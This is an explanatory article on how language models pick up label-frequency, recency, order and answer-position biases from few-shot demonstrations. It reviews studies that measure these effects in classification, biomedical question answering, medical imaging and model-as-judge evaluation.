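# Label-frequency, recency and answer-position biases learned from few-shot prompts

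## Few-shot prompts and the rules they leave open

A few-shot prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, followed by a new case for a language model to answer. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, a user can write out four reviews with their verdicts, add a fifth without one, and let the model complete the text. The method takes no programming and very little data. Its weakness is that the examples also contain regularities their author did not intend. One verdict may occur more often than the other, one verdict has to come last, and the right option in a set of multiple-choice questions may always be in the same position. Language models can respond to these accidental regularities as well as to the task. Researchers have studied the resulting errors since about 2021, mostly as a nuisance for people who use or evaluate models, but the errors also bear on the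 more basic question of what a model learns from examples that leave the task open.

### From a prompt to a label

Each solved example in a prompt is a demonstration, made of an input (here a review) and a label (here the word "Positive" or "Negative"). The following prompt has four demonstrations and one case to answer:

```
Input: A warm, funny film.           Sentiment: Positive
Input: The cast is superb.           Sentiment: Positive
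Input: I loved every minute.         Sentiment: Positive
Input: A dull and lifeless script.   Sentiment: Negative
Input: The ending moved me.          Sentiment:
```

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used this layout for sentiment analysis in *Calibrate Before Use*. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes building such a prompt in two steps, first writing every demonstration into the same template and then joining the pieces. The prompt writer can join them in any order, so four demonstrations allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders.

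A language model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next in the text. (A token is a word or a piece of a word; GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind much of the early work, had about 50,000 of them.) Suppose that after the last "Sentiment:" the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.20. These figures are invented for illustration. The remaining 0.50 lies scattered over tokens that are not labels at all, such as "Mixed" or a line break. Whoever runs the classification ignores those and rescales the two label probabilities so that they add up to one:

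q(y) = p(y | x, C) / Σ p(y′ | x, C)

Here x is the new input, C is everything that precedes it in the prompt, and the sum runs over all the labels y′. The value for "Positive" is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, and the value for "Negative" is 0.40. The answer is the label with the largest value, which Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, write as the argmax of p(y | x, C) over the set of labels. Rescaling divides both numbers by the same amount, so it doesn't change the answer, but it makes them easy to compare with one half, the point at which the answer switches. A shift of 0.15 towards "Negative" would lower 0.60 to 0.45 and change the answer, while a review at 0.95 would drop to 0.80 and stay "Positive". Biases in the prompt therefore mostly change answers when the probability is already close to one half.

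The same procedure covers other formats. The raw probability of a label with several tokens shrinks with its length, so *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) mostly compared likelihoods per token. In multiple-choice tests the labels are the option letters, and the first-token method in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) rescales the probabilities over those letters alone. The procedure can also be used when one model judges another's output. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), the verdict is whichever of "Yes" and "No" has the higher score. The procedure doesn't work only when the model first writes out its reasoning, a chain of thought, because there is then no single next token to read. Researchers instead let the model finish and extract the answer from the text.

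Brown and colleagues called this way of doing a task in-context learning. The demonstrations change what the model computes but not its weights, the numbers set by training. A prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot, and a prompt with one is one-shot. For GPT-3, "few" meant anything from 10 to 100, because that was how many fitted into its input. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one it met in training. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that it is often recognition. They reasoned that a few sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, so in a translation prompt they can only point to an ability the model already has. On either view, the demonstrations have to single out one task among many, and four short lines give little information for doing so.

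### What else the examples fit

The intended rule in the sentiment prompt is to judge whether a review is favourable. All four demonstrations fit this rule, but they also fit others. The one negative review is the only one with five words, so "Negative for five words or more, otherwise Positive" fits equally well. So does repeating the sequence of three Positives and one Negative, regardless of what the reviews say. Two cruder rules, always giving the most common label and repeating the last label, fit less well but matter more for what follows.

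| Rule | Demonstrations it gets right | "The ending moved me." | "The jokes fall flat." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the sentiment | 4 of 4 | Positive | Negative |
| Give the commonest label | 3 of 4 | Positive | Positive |
| Repeat the last label | 2 of the 3 that have a predecessor | Negative | Negative |
| Negative for five words or more | 4 of 4 | Positive | Positive |
| Repeat the run P P P N | 4 of 4 | Positive | Positive |

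With only two labels, no single test case can distinguish all of the first three rules. A favourable review separates "repeat the last label" from the other two, and an unfavourable one separates "give the most common label". If the prompt were tested only on unfavourable reviews, a model that merely repeats the last label would get every answer right.

A rule that gets some of the demonstrations wrong can still affect a language model's output, because the model need not settle on one rule and apply it. Its output is a set of probabilities, and several regularities can affect these at once. The labels are also part of the text that the model continues. Reynolds and McDonell point out that a model processes the examples as a whole and may not treat them as parallel, independent cases. It may instead extend them as a sequence, so it could choose the next label by continuing the pattern P P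 P N, whatever the reviews are about.

Adding one long favourable review would rule out the five-word rule, but no finite set of demonstrations rules out every alternative. Some other rule can always agree with all the demonstrations so far and differ from the intended one on the next case. For example, a rule could give the listed reviews their listed labels and call everything else Negative. What a model does with a new case therefore depends partly on which regularities it tends to favour. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) give a less contrived example in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Their prompt labels favourable film reviews 1 and unfavourable restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. A favourable restaurant review shows which of the two the model has followed, and they use such cases to build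 a formal comparison of rules.

Some demonstrations narrow the set of possible rules much more than others. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) contrasts an "ambiguous" pool of examples, which several rules could explain, with an "identifying" pool that points more firmly to one. An instruction such as "judge the sentiment" can also narrow the set, but Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) observe in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* that real requests are often poorly specified, so the intended task has to be inferred from instructions, examples and context together. Reynolds and McDonell advise writing prompts that are consistent with the wanted continuation and inconsistent with unwanted ones. A prompt can easily do this for label counts by using as many Negatives as Positives, but it cannot fully do so for order, because every prompt has a last label.

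Multiple-choice prompts can contain a rival that fits perfectly:

```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
(A) Mercury  (B) Mars  (C) Venus            Answer: (A)

What is the capital of France?
(A) Paris  (B) Rome  (C) Madrid             Answer: (A)

How many legs does a spider have?
(A) Eight  (B) Six  (C) Ten                 Answer: (A)

Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
(A) Helium  (B) Carbon dioxide  (C) Neon    Answer:
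```

The rules "choose the correct option" and "write (A)" both fit all three demonstrations, but they give different answers to the last question, where the correct option is (B). *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) describes a prompt of this kind from earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, in which the answer to every demonstration was "(A)".

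### The biases and how they differ

Majority-label bias makes a model more likely to predict the label that occurs most often in the demonstrations. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) describes it as a tendency to favour the prevailing answer even on inputs that call for a different one. Recency bias makes a model more likely to predict labels that occur near the end. Both names come from Zhao and colleagues. In the sentiment prompt, majority-label bias favours "Positive" and recency bias favours "Negative", so the order P P P N is useful for comparing their strength. If the unfavourable review comes first instead, both biases favour "Positive".

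Order sensitivity is broader than recency bias. It covers any change in a model's answers when the same demonstrations appear in a different order. The 24 orders of the sentiment prompt produce only four label sequences, one for each position of the single Negative, and six orders share each sequence. If the first two reviews swap places, the labels are still P P P N. A changed answer would then count as order sensitivity, but neither the label counts nor the last label could explain it. Majority-label bias by itself would not change the answer under any reordering.

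An answer-position pattern is a regularity in where a prompt's multiple-choice demonstrations place the correct option, such as always at (A). Selection bias is a model's preference for certain option letters or positions before it sees any demonstrations. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured selection bias mainly with zero-shot prompts to exclude biases that come from examples. They distinguish two possible sources, token bias (a preference for a letter itself) and position bias (a preference for a place in the list, such as the first). *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that moving the correct answer between positions cannot separate the two biases, because the letter A normally stays with the first position. Zheng and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, so that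 B could label the first option, and in another version removed them.

The terminology in this area is not settled. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use "position bias" for roughly what Zheng and colleagues call "selection bias". They add that few-shot examples may introduce a bias of their own if some letters are the correct answer more often than others. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) is about the order of the options within a question, not the order of the demonstrations.

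In the always-(A) prompt, (A) is the most common answer in the examples, the most recent one and the first option listed, and the model may have favored it anyway. If the model answers (A) to the question about photosynthesis, that one answer is not enough to tell which of these was responsible, or whether the model simply did not know.

Zhao and colleagues also describe common-token bias, a model's preference for words that are frequent in its training text, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia". This bias occurs even without demonstrations, and changing the label words can alter it. The unintended rules in a few-shot prompt come instead from how the labels are arranged.

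### Changing one feature at a time

The basic test for an unintended rule is to change one feature of the demonstrations, hold the test case fixed, and count the answers that change. In the sentiment prompt, one could move the unfavourable review from last place to first, which leaves the four reviews, their labels and the label counts the same. If the answer to "The ending moved me." then changes from "Negative" to "Positive", the order of the demonstrations is responsible, because the model always gives the likeliest label and so its answer cannot change by chance.

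Over many test cases this gives a rate, which Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, call prediction change: the number of answers that flip divided by the number of questions. They used it to study the effect of moving an unchanged block of demonstrations to another part of the prompt. Accuracy alone can miss such effects. If 10 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and another 10 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same while prediction change is 20%.

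However, counting flipped answers doesn't show which option the bias favours. Chua and colleagues therefore pick a particular wrong option and record how often the model chooses it with and without the biasing feature in the prompt. If the model chose it 40% of the time with the feature and 15% without, the effect would be 25 percentage points.

Some shifts in label probability don't change the answer. A label that falls from 0.95 to 0.80 is still the most probable. Reif and Schwartz therefore measure label bias in two ways. The first measure averages each label's probability over test inputs, weighting the true classes equally, and takes half the summed distance from an even split. Averages of 0.55 and 0.45 give ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. The second compares the model's accuracy on the different classes. The two measures can give very different results. A model that gives "yes" a probability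 of 0.55 on every input has a small score on the first, but it always answers "yes" and so gets every "no" input wrong.

Changing only one feature of a prompt is difficult. Order is easy to change alone, and answer position is nearly as easy, because one can swap the contents of two options and correct the letter. Label counts are harder. To go from three Positives and one Negative to two of each, one has to replace a favourable review, which brings in new text, or give it a false label, which damages the intended rule. Ahmad and colleagues had this problem when they studied a model that judges answers to questions about videos. They held the judged answers fixed and varied the share of "Yes" verdicts among four demonstrations from one quarter to three quarters. But each set consisted of different examples, and the set with the most "Yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types,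 so they needed further comparisons to argue that the verdicts mattered rather than these other differences. The usual way to reduce this problem is to average over several draws of examples for each label count.

If the test cases have the same label imbalance as the demonstrations, a model that always gives the most common label will score well, and its majority-label bias will look like skill. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* deals with this by using a score that gives 50% to a model that always gives the same answer, however rare the other class is.

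## The effect of label counts in the examples

Zhao and colleagues ran their 2021 experiments on three sizes of GPT-3 (2.7B, 13B and 175B, where B means billion weights) and on its predecessor, GPT-2 (1.5B). All four are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Six of the test sets were classification tasks, which included sorting film reviews into two classes, questions into six types, and short texts into 14 topics. The remaining tasks were fact retrieval, where the model completes a sentence such as "Obama was born in", and information extraction, where it copies out a detail such as the airline in a travel request.

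### Early results with GPT-3

The main test of label counts ran the smallest GPT-3 on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. Zhao and colleagues wrote prompts with four demonstrations and varied the number of Positives and the order of the demonstrations. They then counted how often the model answered "Positive" on a set of reviews, half of which were favourable, so an accurate model would give that answer about half the time. When one label outnumbered the other in the prompt, the model usually strongly favoured the more common label, and its accuracy fell sharply. However, a single Negative in last place could outweigh three Positives.

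Zhao and colleagues give this breakdown only for the 2.7B model, so it doesn't show whether label counts affected the 175B model's predictions less. They found that the larger models' accuracy could still vary widely from prompt to prompt, but label counts are only one possible reason.

One demonstration could be worse than none. On the 14-topic task, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues traced such drops to the model frequently repeating the label of the only example. The topics in this dataset are equally common, so a model that always repeated that label would be right about 7% of the time. The model's accuracy was well above that, so the text it had to classify still had some effect on its answers. This test can't separate the effect of a label's count from that of its position, because the label of a single demonstration is both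 the most common label and the last one.

In a fact-retrieval task, the 2.7B model saw four completed facts and had to complete a fifth. In 50.2% of cases its answer repeated one of the four in the prompt, although a repeat was correct in only 24.7% of cases. Even if the model got all of those cases right, at least a quarter of its answers were wrong repeats. Zhao and colleagues count this as majority-label bias too, but the name fits less well here because the four answers can all be different, with none in the majority. The result shows a preference for answers that occur in the prompt, which may or may not have the same cause as a preference for Positive when the prompt has three Positive examples and one Negative.

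*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) describes a later experiment that changed the label count by just one example. The prompts contained two to four demonstrations of each label, in random order. The labels were the arbitrary words "foo" and "bar", and the correct answer to every test case was "foo". In all but one combination of model and dataset, removing a "foo" demonstration lowered accuracy and removing a "bar" demonstration raised it. The rise is the more informative result, because having fewer examples to learn the task from would not by itself make a model more accurate. Removing a "bar" must have tilted the model towards "foo", which improved accuracy only because every test case was a "foo".

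### When following the counts costs accuracy

The same tilt can therefore lower accuracy on one test set and raise it on another. Suppose that a model correctly labels 80% of favourable reviews and 80% of unfavourable ones. A prompt with mostly Positive demonstrations then tilts it towards "Positive", so that it gets 92% of the favourable reviews right but only 60% of the unfavourable ones. (These figures are invented.) If a is the accuracy on favourable reviews, b the accuracy on unfavourable ones, and π the share of favourable reviews in the test set, then

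accuracy = π × a + (1 − π) × b

The tilt adds 12 points to a and takes 20 points from b, and the value of π decides which of these matters more.

| Favourable reviews in the test set | Accuracy without the tilt | Accuracy with the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 68% |
| 50% | 80% | 76% |
| 62.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 75% | 80% | 84% |

The tilt lowers accuracy by four points on the balanced set and raises it by four points on a set with three favourable reviews for every unfavourable one. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy on the second set would conclude that the skewed prompt was better, even though the model has become no better at telling the two kinds of review apart. The average of a and b, which gives both classes equal weight, falls from 80% to 76% in every row, so it reveals the problem whatever the mix of reviews.

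Zhao and colleagues saw such large losses because SST-2 has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, so a model that followed the three-to-one label ratio in its prompt was using the wrong ratio for the reviews it had to judge.

The way the prompt's author chose the examples also matters. If they are a random sample of the cases the model will be given, their label counts contain some information about those cases, which a model loses if it ignores the counts. If the author picked one or two clear examples of each label by hand, the counts reflect only the author's choices. A prompt rarely states how the examples were chosen, so the model usually has no direct evidence of whether the counts are informative.

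High accuracy may not be the goal when one class is rare, because a tilt towards the common class lowers accuracy only slightly but can make the model miss most of the rare cases. For this situation, Szczęsny et al. propose Class-few-shot, a method that balances the classes among the demonstrations. One version alternates examples of the most common class with examples of the least common one. The main aim is to raise recall on rare classes, which is the share of their true cases that the model finds. The class proportions in a balanced prompt deliberately differ from the real ones, which could lower overall accuracy on a skewed test set even while recall improves.

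### Model size and instruction tuning

The GPT-3 results come from models that almost nobody uses any more, and later models often depend less on the label counts. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, has one of the cleaner comparisons. The developers tested four of their own models on SST-2, again with four demonstrations. Two were base models, with 2 billion and 7 billion weights, and the other two were the same models after further training to follow instructions (instruction tuning). The developers tested each review with every unbalanced mix of labels in the demonstrations and checked whether the model's answer depended on which label was in the majority.

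They measured this dependence with Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0, for no association, to 1, for a perfect one. With two majorities and two possible answers, it is

V = √(χ² / n)

where n is the number of answers and χ² measures how far the observed counts depart from those expected if the answers had nothing to do with the majority. If both majorities and both answers are equally frequent, V is simply a difference between two rates. A V of 0.33 would then mean, for example, that the model answers "Positive" 66.5% of the time after mostly Positive demonstrations and 33.5% of the time after mostly Negative ones.

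V was 0.33 for the 2B base model and 0.12 for the 7B base model. For the instruction-tuned versions it was 0.04 and 0.01. Instruction tuning reduced V more than the increase in size did, so the small tuned model depended less on the label counts than the large base model. The developers conclude that larger and instruction-tuned models rely less on the majority label.

That conclusion fits the numbers, but V could be small for two reasons. The tilt may have shrunk, or it may remain while the model now classifies the reviews so confidently that few answers change. The second explanation is plausible because film reviews are an easy task for a capable model. V counts only answers, so it would be small in both cases. If the tilt remains, the bias could reappear on a harder task.

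### Yes and No in biomedical questions

In *RAMBLA*, Bolton, Poyiadzi and colleagues (2024) tested four chat models as assistants for biomedical researchers. Each question, such as whether some treatment works, came from the title of a research article, and the model had to answer Yes or No after reading the article's abstract without its conclusion. The prompt contained four solved examples in one of eight label patterns, from four Noes (NNNN) to four Yeses (YYYY).

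The results for each pattern include a column called "bias for Yes", and this column is best read as the share of Yes answers on a balanced set of questions. Its average distance from one half reproduces the overall bias scores that Bolton and colleagues report for all four models. On that reading, the models gave these shares of Yes answers:

| Labels of the examples, in order | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-Instruct |
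|---|---|---|---|---|
| N N N N | 47.3% | 60.1% | 46.0% | 18.5% |
| N N N Y | 51.3% | 56.9% | 34.1% | 12.6% |
| N N Y Y | 51.6% | 57.4% | 23.2% | 14.5% |
| N Y N Y | 51.6% | 56.1% | 22.4% | 17.9% |
| Y N Y N | 54.5% | 57.5% | 98.7% | 45.0% |
| Y Y N N | 54.7% | 57.8% | 98.4% | 46.7% |
| Y Y Y N | 55.3% | 55.9% | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| Y Y Y Y | 56.5% | 57.2% | 98.4% | 42.6% |

GPT-4 answered Yes more often when more of the examples were Yeses, as majority-label bias predicts, but the difference between the two extremes was only about nine percentage points. The difference between one Yes in four and three Yeses in four was four points, and much of that may come from the order of the examples. Among the four patterns with two Yeses each, GPT-4 answered Yes about three points more often when the first example was a Yes. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of the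 model's positive answers that are right, stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 throughout.

The other three models didn't follow the counts in any simple way. GPT-3.5 answered Yes most often after four No examples. Llama-2 answered Yes almost every time when the first example was a Yes, whatever came after it. When the first example was a No, it answered Yes less often as the number of Yeses in the prompt went up, which is the opposite of majority-label bias. Mistral's answers also depended mostly on the first label. Adding examples could make these two smaller models perform much worse. Llama-2's F1 score was 0.75 without examples and between 0.34 and 0.48 with four, although the wording of the two prompts also differed.

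Llama-2's share of Yes answers went from 34% with NNNY to 99% with YYYN. The balanced patterns show that the first label was responsible, but a researcher who compared only NNNY with YYYN would have attributed the change to a very large majority-label bias. Researchers can make this mistake in any study that varies label counts without also varying the order.

The results for GPT-4 are less certain than they appear in the table. Bolton and colleagues drew the examples at random but ran the task only once, so a different draw could have shifted any figure by a few points. They also give no confidence intervals for the shares of Yes answers. A nine-point change on one dataset supports the claim that GPT-4 was much less sensitive than GPT-3 2.7B, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining effect is. The abstracts probably also reduced the effect, since a model that finds the answer in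 the text it is given is less likely to rely on anything else in the prompt.

### Medical images

The evidence from images looks quite different. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested whether label counts affect models that read medical images, partly because earlier work had suggested that newer models might be less sensitive to these counts. They asked three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether a skin lesion in a photograph was malignant and, in a separate task, whether a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung (pneumothorax).

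Xu and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations constant, raised the share with a positive diagnosis, and recorded how often the model gave a positive diagnosis on a fixed set of test images. The rate of positive answers rose roughly linearly with the share of positive demonstrations, except in two results on chest X-rays where every demonstration was positive. They left out Claude's results for the X-rays because it declined to answer too often.

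GPT-4o is newer than the GPT-4 model in the biomedical study, so newer models don't always follow the label counts less. Task difficulty is a more likely reason for the difference. A general-purpose model may have little confidence about whether a lesion is malignant, so even a modest bias toward one label could change many of its answers. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is correct, the counts within a single study would mostly change the answers on images that are hard for the model.

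Xu and colleagues also looked at label counts within groups of patients. The skin images came from people with light skin (types I and II on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin tone) and dark skin (types V and VI). In some prompts, malignant lesions were more common in one group's demonstrations than in the other's. The models then tended to predict malignancy more often for new patients from that group, with a difference between the groups of up to 30 percentage points in each model. Between men and women in the chest X-rays, the largest difference was closer to 10 points.

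A general bias towards the most common label can't explain this result, because it would have affected both groups of patients in the same direction. Both groups appeared with the same prompt, and so with the same overall label counts. The models must have combined those counts with a visible feature of the patient. Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker for the X-rays because the models had more trouble telling a patient's sex from an X-ray than skin tone from a photograph. Their tests of how well the models recognized each feature are consistent with this. Majority-label bias can therefore be more selective than its name implies.

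They advise matching each label's share of the prompt examples to its share of the cases the model will classify, both overall and within each group of patients. A quarter of the lesions in the skin test set were malignant, so a prompt with half of its examples malignant would push the model towards too many positive diagnoses. Szczęsny et al. instead propose balancing the labels, which aims to catch more of the rare cases rather than to produce the right number of positive diagnoses. In cancer screening, where a missed tumour usually does more harm than a false alarm, deliberately favouring "malignant" could be worth the loss of accuracy.

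Matching the label counts didn't make predictions equal for light and dark skin, either. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted malignancy almost as often for one as for the other. As Xu and colleagues added examples with the same rate of malignancy for both, it came to predict malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin. Something in the examples other than the label counts must have caused this, but the researchers don't identify it.

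The test sets had only 104 skin images and 100 X-rays, and Xu and colleagues repeated each measurement with only three different draws of examples. They also put several test images into each prompt to save money, so one answer may have influenced the next. These limitations are unlikely to have produced the steady rise across several models and two datasets, but they make the exact slope uncertain.

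### Models as judges

Label counts can also affect the scores that other models receive. In the study of video answers by Ahmad and colleagues, the judge was Llama-3.1-8B. It compared each answer with a reference answer from one of two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and accepted or rejected it. For 200 answers from each benchmark, two people gave their own verdicts, with another language model settling the cases where they disagreed. The judge's acceptance rate jumped with only one of the four sets of examples:

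| Share of Yes in the judge's examples | NExT-QA answers accepted | MSVD-QA answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 50%, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 50%, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When most of the example verdicts in the prompt were Yes, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human reference on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. Mostly No verdicts did not lower the rate by a comparable amount. Since the answers stayed the same, only the judge's examples can have caused the increase.

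The Yes-heavy prompt changed the kind of mistakes the judge made but hardly changed their total number. On NExT-QA, the judge disagreed with the human verdict on 73 of the 200 answers after the Yes-heavy prompt, and on 82 and 69 after the two balanced ones. With the balanced prompts, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were about equally common and largely cancelled out. With the Yes-heavy prompt, there were 66 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections. Because the benchmark reports the share of accepted answers as the score, the video model's score went up by about 30 points. Checking only how often the judge agreed with people would not have revealed this.

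Ahmad and colleagues explain the one-sided effect by the judge's existing bias towards Yes. More Yes verdicts in the examples reinforce this bias, while more No verdicts first have to cancel it. The table offers little support for this explanation, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans in three of four cases. An uneven spread of probabilities would be enough to produce a one-sided effect. If many rejected answers lie just below the point where the verdict switches and few accepted ones lie just above it, a push towards Yes changes many more verdicts than an equal push towards No. Ahmad and colleagues didn't record the probabilities, so their data can't confirm either account.

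The case for label counts as the cause also rests on a single Yes-heavy set, the one with the unusual mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this mix cannot explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, because the judge's acceptance rate varied by only about nine points between question types. When they ran the judge with one example instead of four, sets with a Yes example gave higher scores than sets with a No example, by about 5 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other. This is weak support, because there were only two sets of each kind and scores on NExT-QA ranged over 18 points depending on which example the judge saw.

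The order of the examples is another possible cause of the jump. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order within each set fixed, but the sets could still end in different verdicts. If the Yes-heavy set ended in a Yes, recency bias could have contributed. The asymmetry is even less certain than the jump because it depends on one No-heavy set. A more extreme skew towards No might lower the acceptance rate, but nobody has tested this with the same judge.

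### Evidence from 2026 models

Some recent models still use examples poorly when the label counts are uneven. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* compares few-shot prompting with a method that uses the same past cases, but in which the language model only turns each case into numbers and a separate statistical model makes the prediction. The language models were Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3.5, up to 27B. On five tasks that required judging reasoning steps, where the past cases had unbalanced labels, the separate model's average score was 14.51 percentage points higher than that of few-shot prompting, with each class weighted equally in the score.

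The examples evidently contained information that the prompted models failed to use. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the imbalance, because the separate predictor also did better in the paper's main comparison across 50 benchmarks, which was not about imbalance. In that comparison, three of the four language models did worse with examples than without, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 53.49% to 41.87%. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar drop when they gave GPT-3 a single example, but the 50-benchmark comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label counts.

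A search of 2026 preprints found no test of label counts on that year's frontier models. The strongest models in the studies above are the 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When judging skin lesions, all three favored the labels that appeared more often in the examples.

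## The effect of the last examples and of their order

Reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's answers even when the label counts stay the same. On the biomedical questions, Llama-2 answered Yes almost every time the first example's answer was Yes. Researchers first measured the effect of an example's position in GPT-3, which instead favoured the labels near the end of the prompt.

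### The last label in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues found this recency bias with the same film-review test they used for label counts. After four examples in the order P P P N, the smallest GPT-3 answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. Majority-label bias alone would have kept that figure below half. The model also strongly preferred "Negative" after P P N N, where the label counts are equal. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes a more extreme case where a single corrective example reversed the answers when it came last but had no effect when it came first.

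The bias also appeared in the fact-retrieval task. For each of the four examples, Zhao and colleagues recorded how often the model repeated that example's answer and how often that answer was correct for the new sentence. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the excess repetition.

| Position of the example | Model repeated its answer | Answer was correct | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
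| 1 | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 |
| 2 | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 |
| 3 | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 |
| 4 (last) | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 |

The excess for the last two examples is nearly twice that for the first two, but it doesn't rise steadily from one example to the next. The model repeated the third answer more often than the fourth, and the fourth has the largest excess only because it was correct less often. The four repeat rates add up to 97.2%, although the model repeated an answer from the prompt in only 50.2% of cases, probably because examples sometimes shared an answer and one repeat then counted at several positions. These figures therefore don't fully separate the effects of neighbouring positions.

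For film reviews, Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four examples and tested every order of each set. Reordering alone could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. The spread across prompts remained large with 16 examples. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of this spread to recency bias, but some later papers report this finding backwards. For example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Order Matters* that GPT-3 relied too heavily on early examples.

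### All 24 orders of four examples

Recency bias doesn't seem to be the only reason order matters. If it were, prompt writers could avoid the problem by not ending on a run of one label, but Lu and colleagues looked for a rule of this kind and didn't find one. They took two favourable and two unfavourable film reviews, wrote prompts in all 24 orders, and ran them on four sizes of GPT-2 and several sizes of GPT-3. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%.

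An order that worked well in one model could fail in another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 (1.5B) and 51.6% with the next size down (0.8B). Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy in each model and computed the rank correlation between models. This correlation is 1 when two models rank the orders identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It was 0.05 between the 2.7B and 175B versions of GPT-3.

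That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 175B model did well with almost any order of these reviews. In the main results, its accuracy was 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or one or two reviews in a test set of 256. The 24 orders were nearly tied, so their ranking was mostly noise and could hardly correlate with anything. The drop from 88.7% to 51.6% is better evidence because both models in that comparison were sensitive to order.

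Increasing model size helped more on some tasks than on others. On film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 10.7 points in the 2.7B model to 0.6 in the 175B model. On Subj, a dataset for telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the 175B model averaged only 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. These runs also used different sets of examples, so not all of the spread comes from order. In GPT-2, adding examples raised accuracy, but the spread between orders stayed large and sometimes grew.

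### Choosing an order without labelled data

Lu and colleagues developed a way to choose an order without labelled data, because few-shot prompts are most useful when no such data exist. With a few hundred labelled cases, one could instead test every order and keep the best. Their method relies on the observation that most bad orders make a model give nearly the same label to every input.

The method first uses the model to generate test inputs. For each of the 24 orders of the four examples, the model continues the prompt with new reviews and labels in the same format. These labels may be wrong, so the method keeps only the reviews. It then classifies all the reviews with each of the 24 prompts and scores each prompt by its entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the labels.

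There are two versions of the score. Global entropy (GlobalE) uses the share p(v) of invented reviews that receive each label v:

GlobalE = − Σ p(v) log p(v)

Local entropy (LocalE) applies the same formula to the model's label probabilities for each review and averages the results. In both versions, a higher score counts as better. The following example has three orders and four reviews, and the reviews and probabilities are invented. The logarithms are to base 2, so the highest possible score with two labels is 1.

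| Order | Probability of "Positive" for each review | Answers | GlobalE | LocalE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.30, 0.20 | P P N N | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | P P P P | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | P P P P | 0.00 | 0.99 |

For order A, half of the answers are Positive, so GlobalE is −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = 1. For order B, every answer is Positive, so GlobalE is 0. LocalE is also higher for A than for B, because the model is very confident about some reviews under B. But LocalE is highest for order C, even though the model doesn't distinguish the reviews at all under C. This is because LocalE penalizes overconfidence, and the model isn't overconfident about any review under C.

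GlobalE has a different weakness. It gives a high score to an even split of answers whether or not they are right, so a model that got every review wrong under order A would still score 1. It is also unsuitable for tasks where the labels should not be about equally common, such as screening for a rare disease.

Lu and colleagues kept the four orders with the highest scores. Across eleven classification datasets, this improved accuracy by a relative 13% on average with GlobalE and 9.6% with LocalE. A relative gain of 13% would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 68%. On film reviews, GlobalE raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, and choosing the four best orders using the correct labels would have given 86.1%. The 175B model had little room to improve on this task, and its accuracy stayed at 93.9%.

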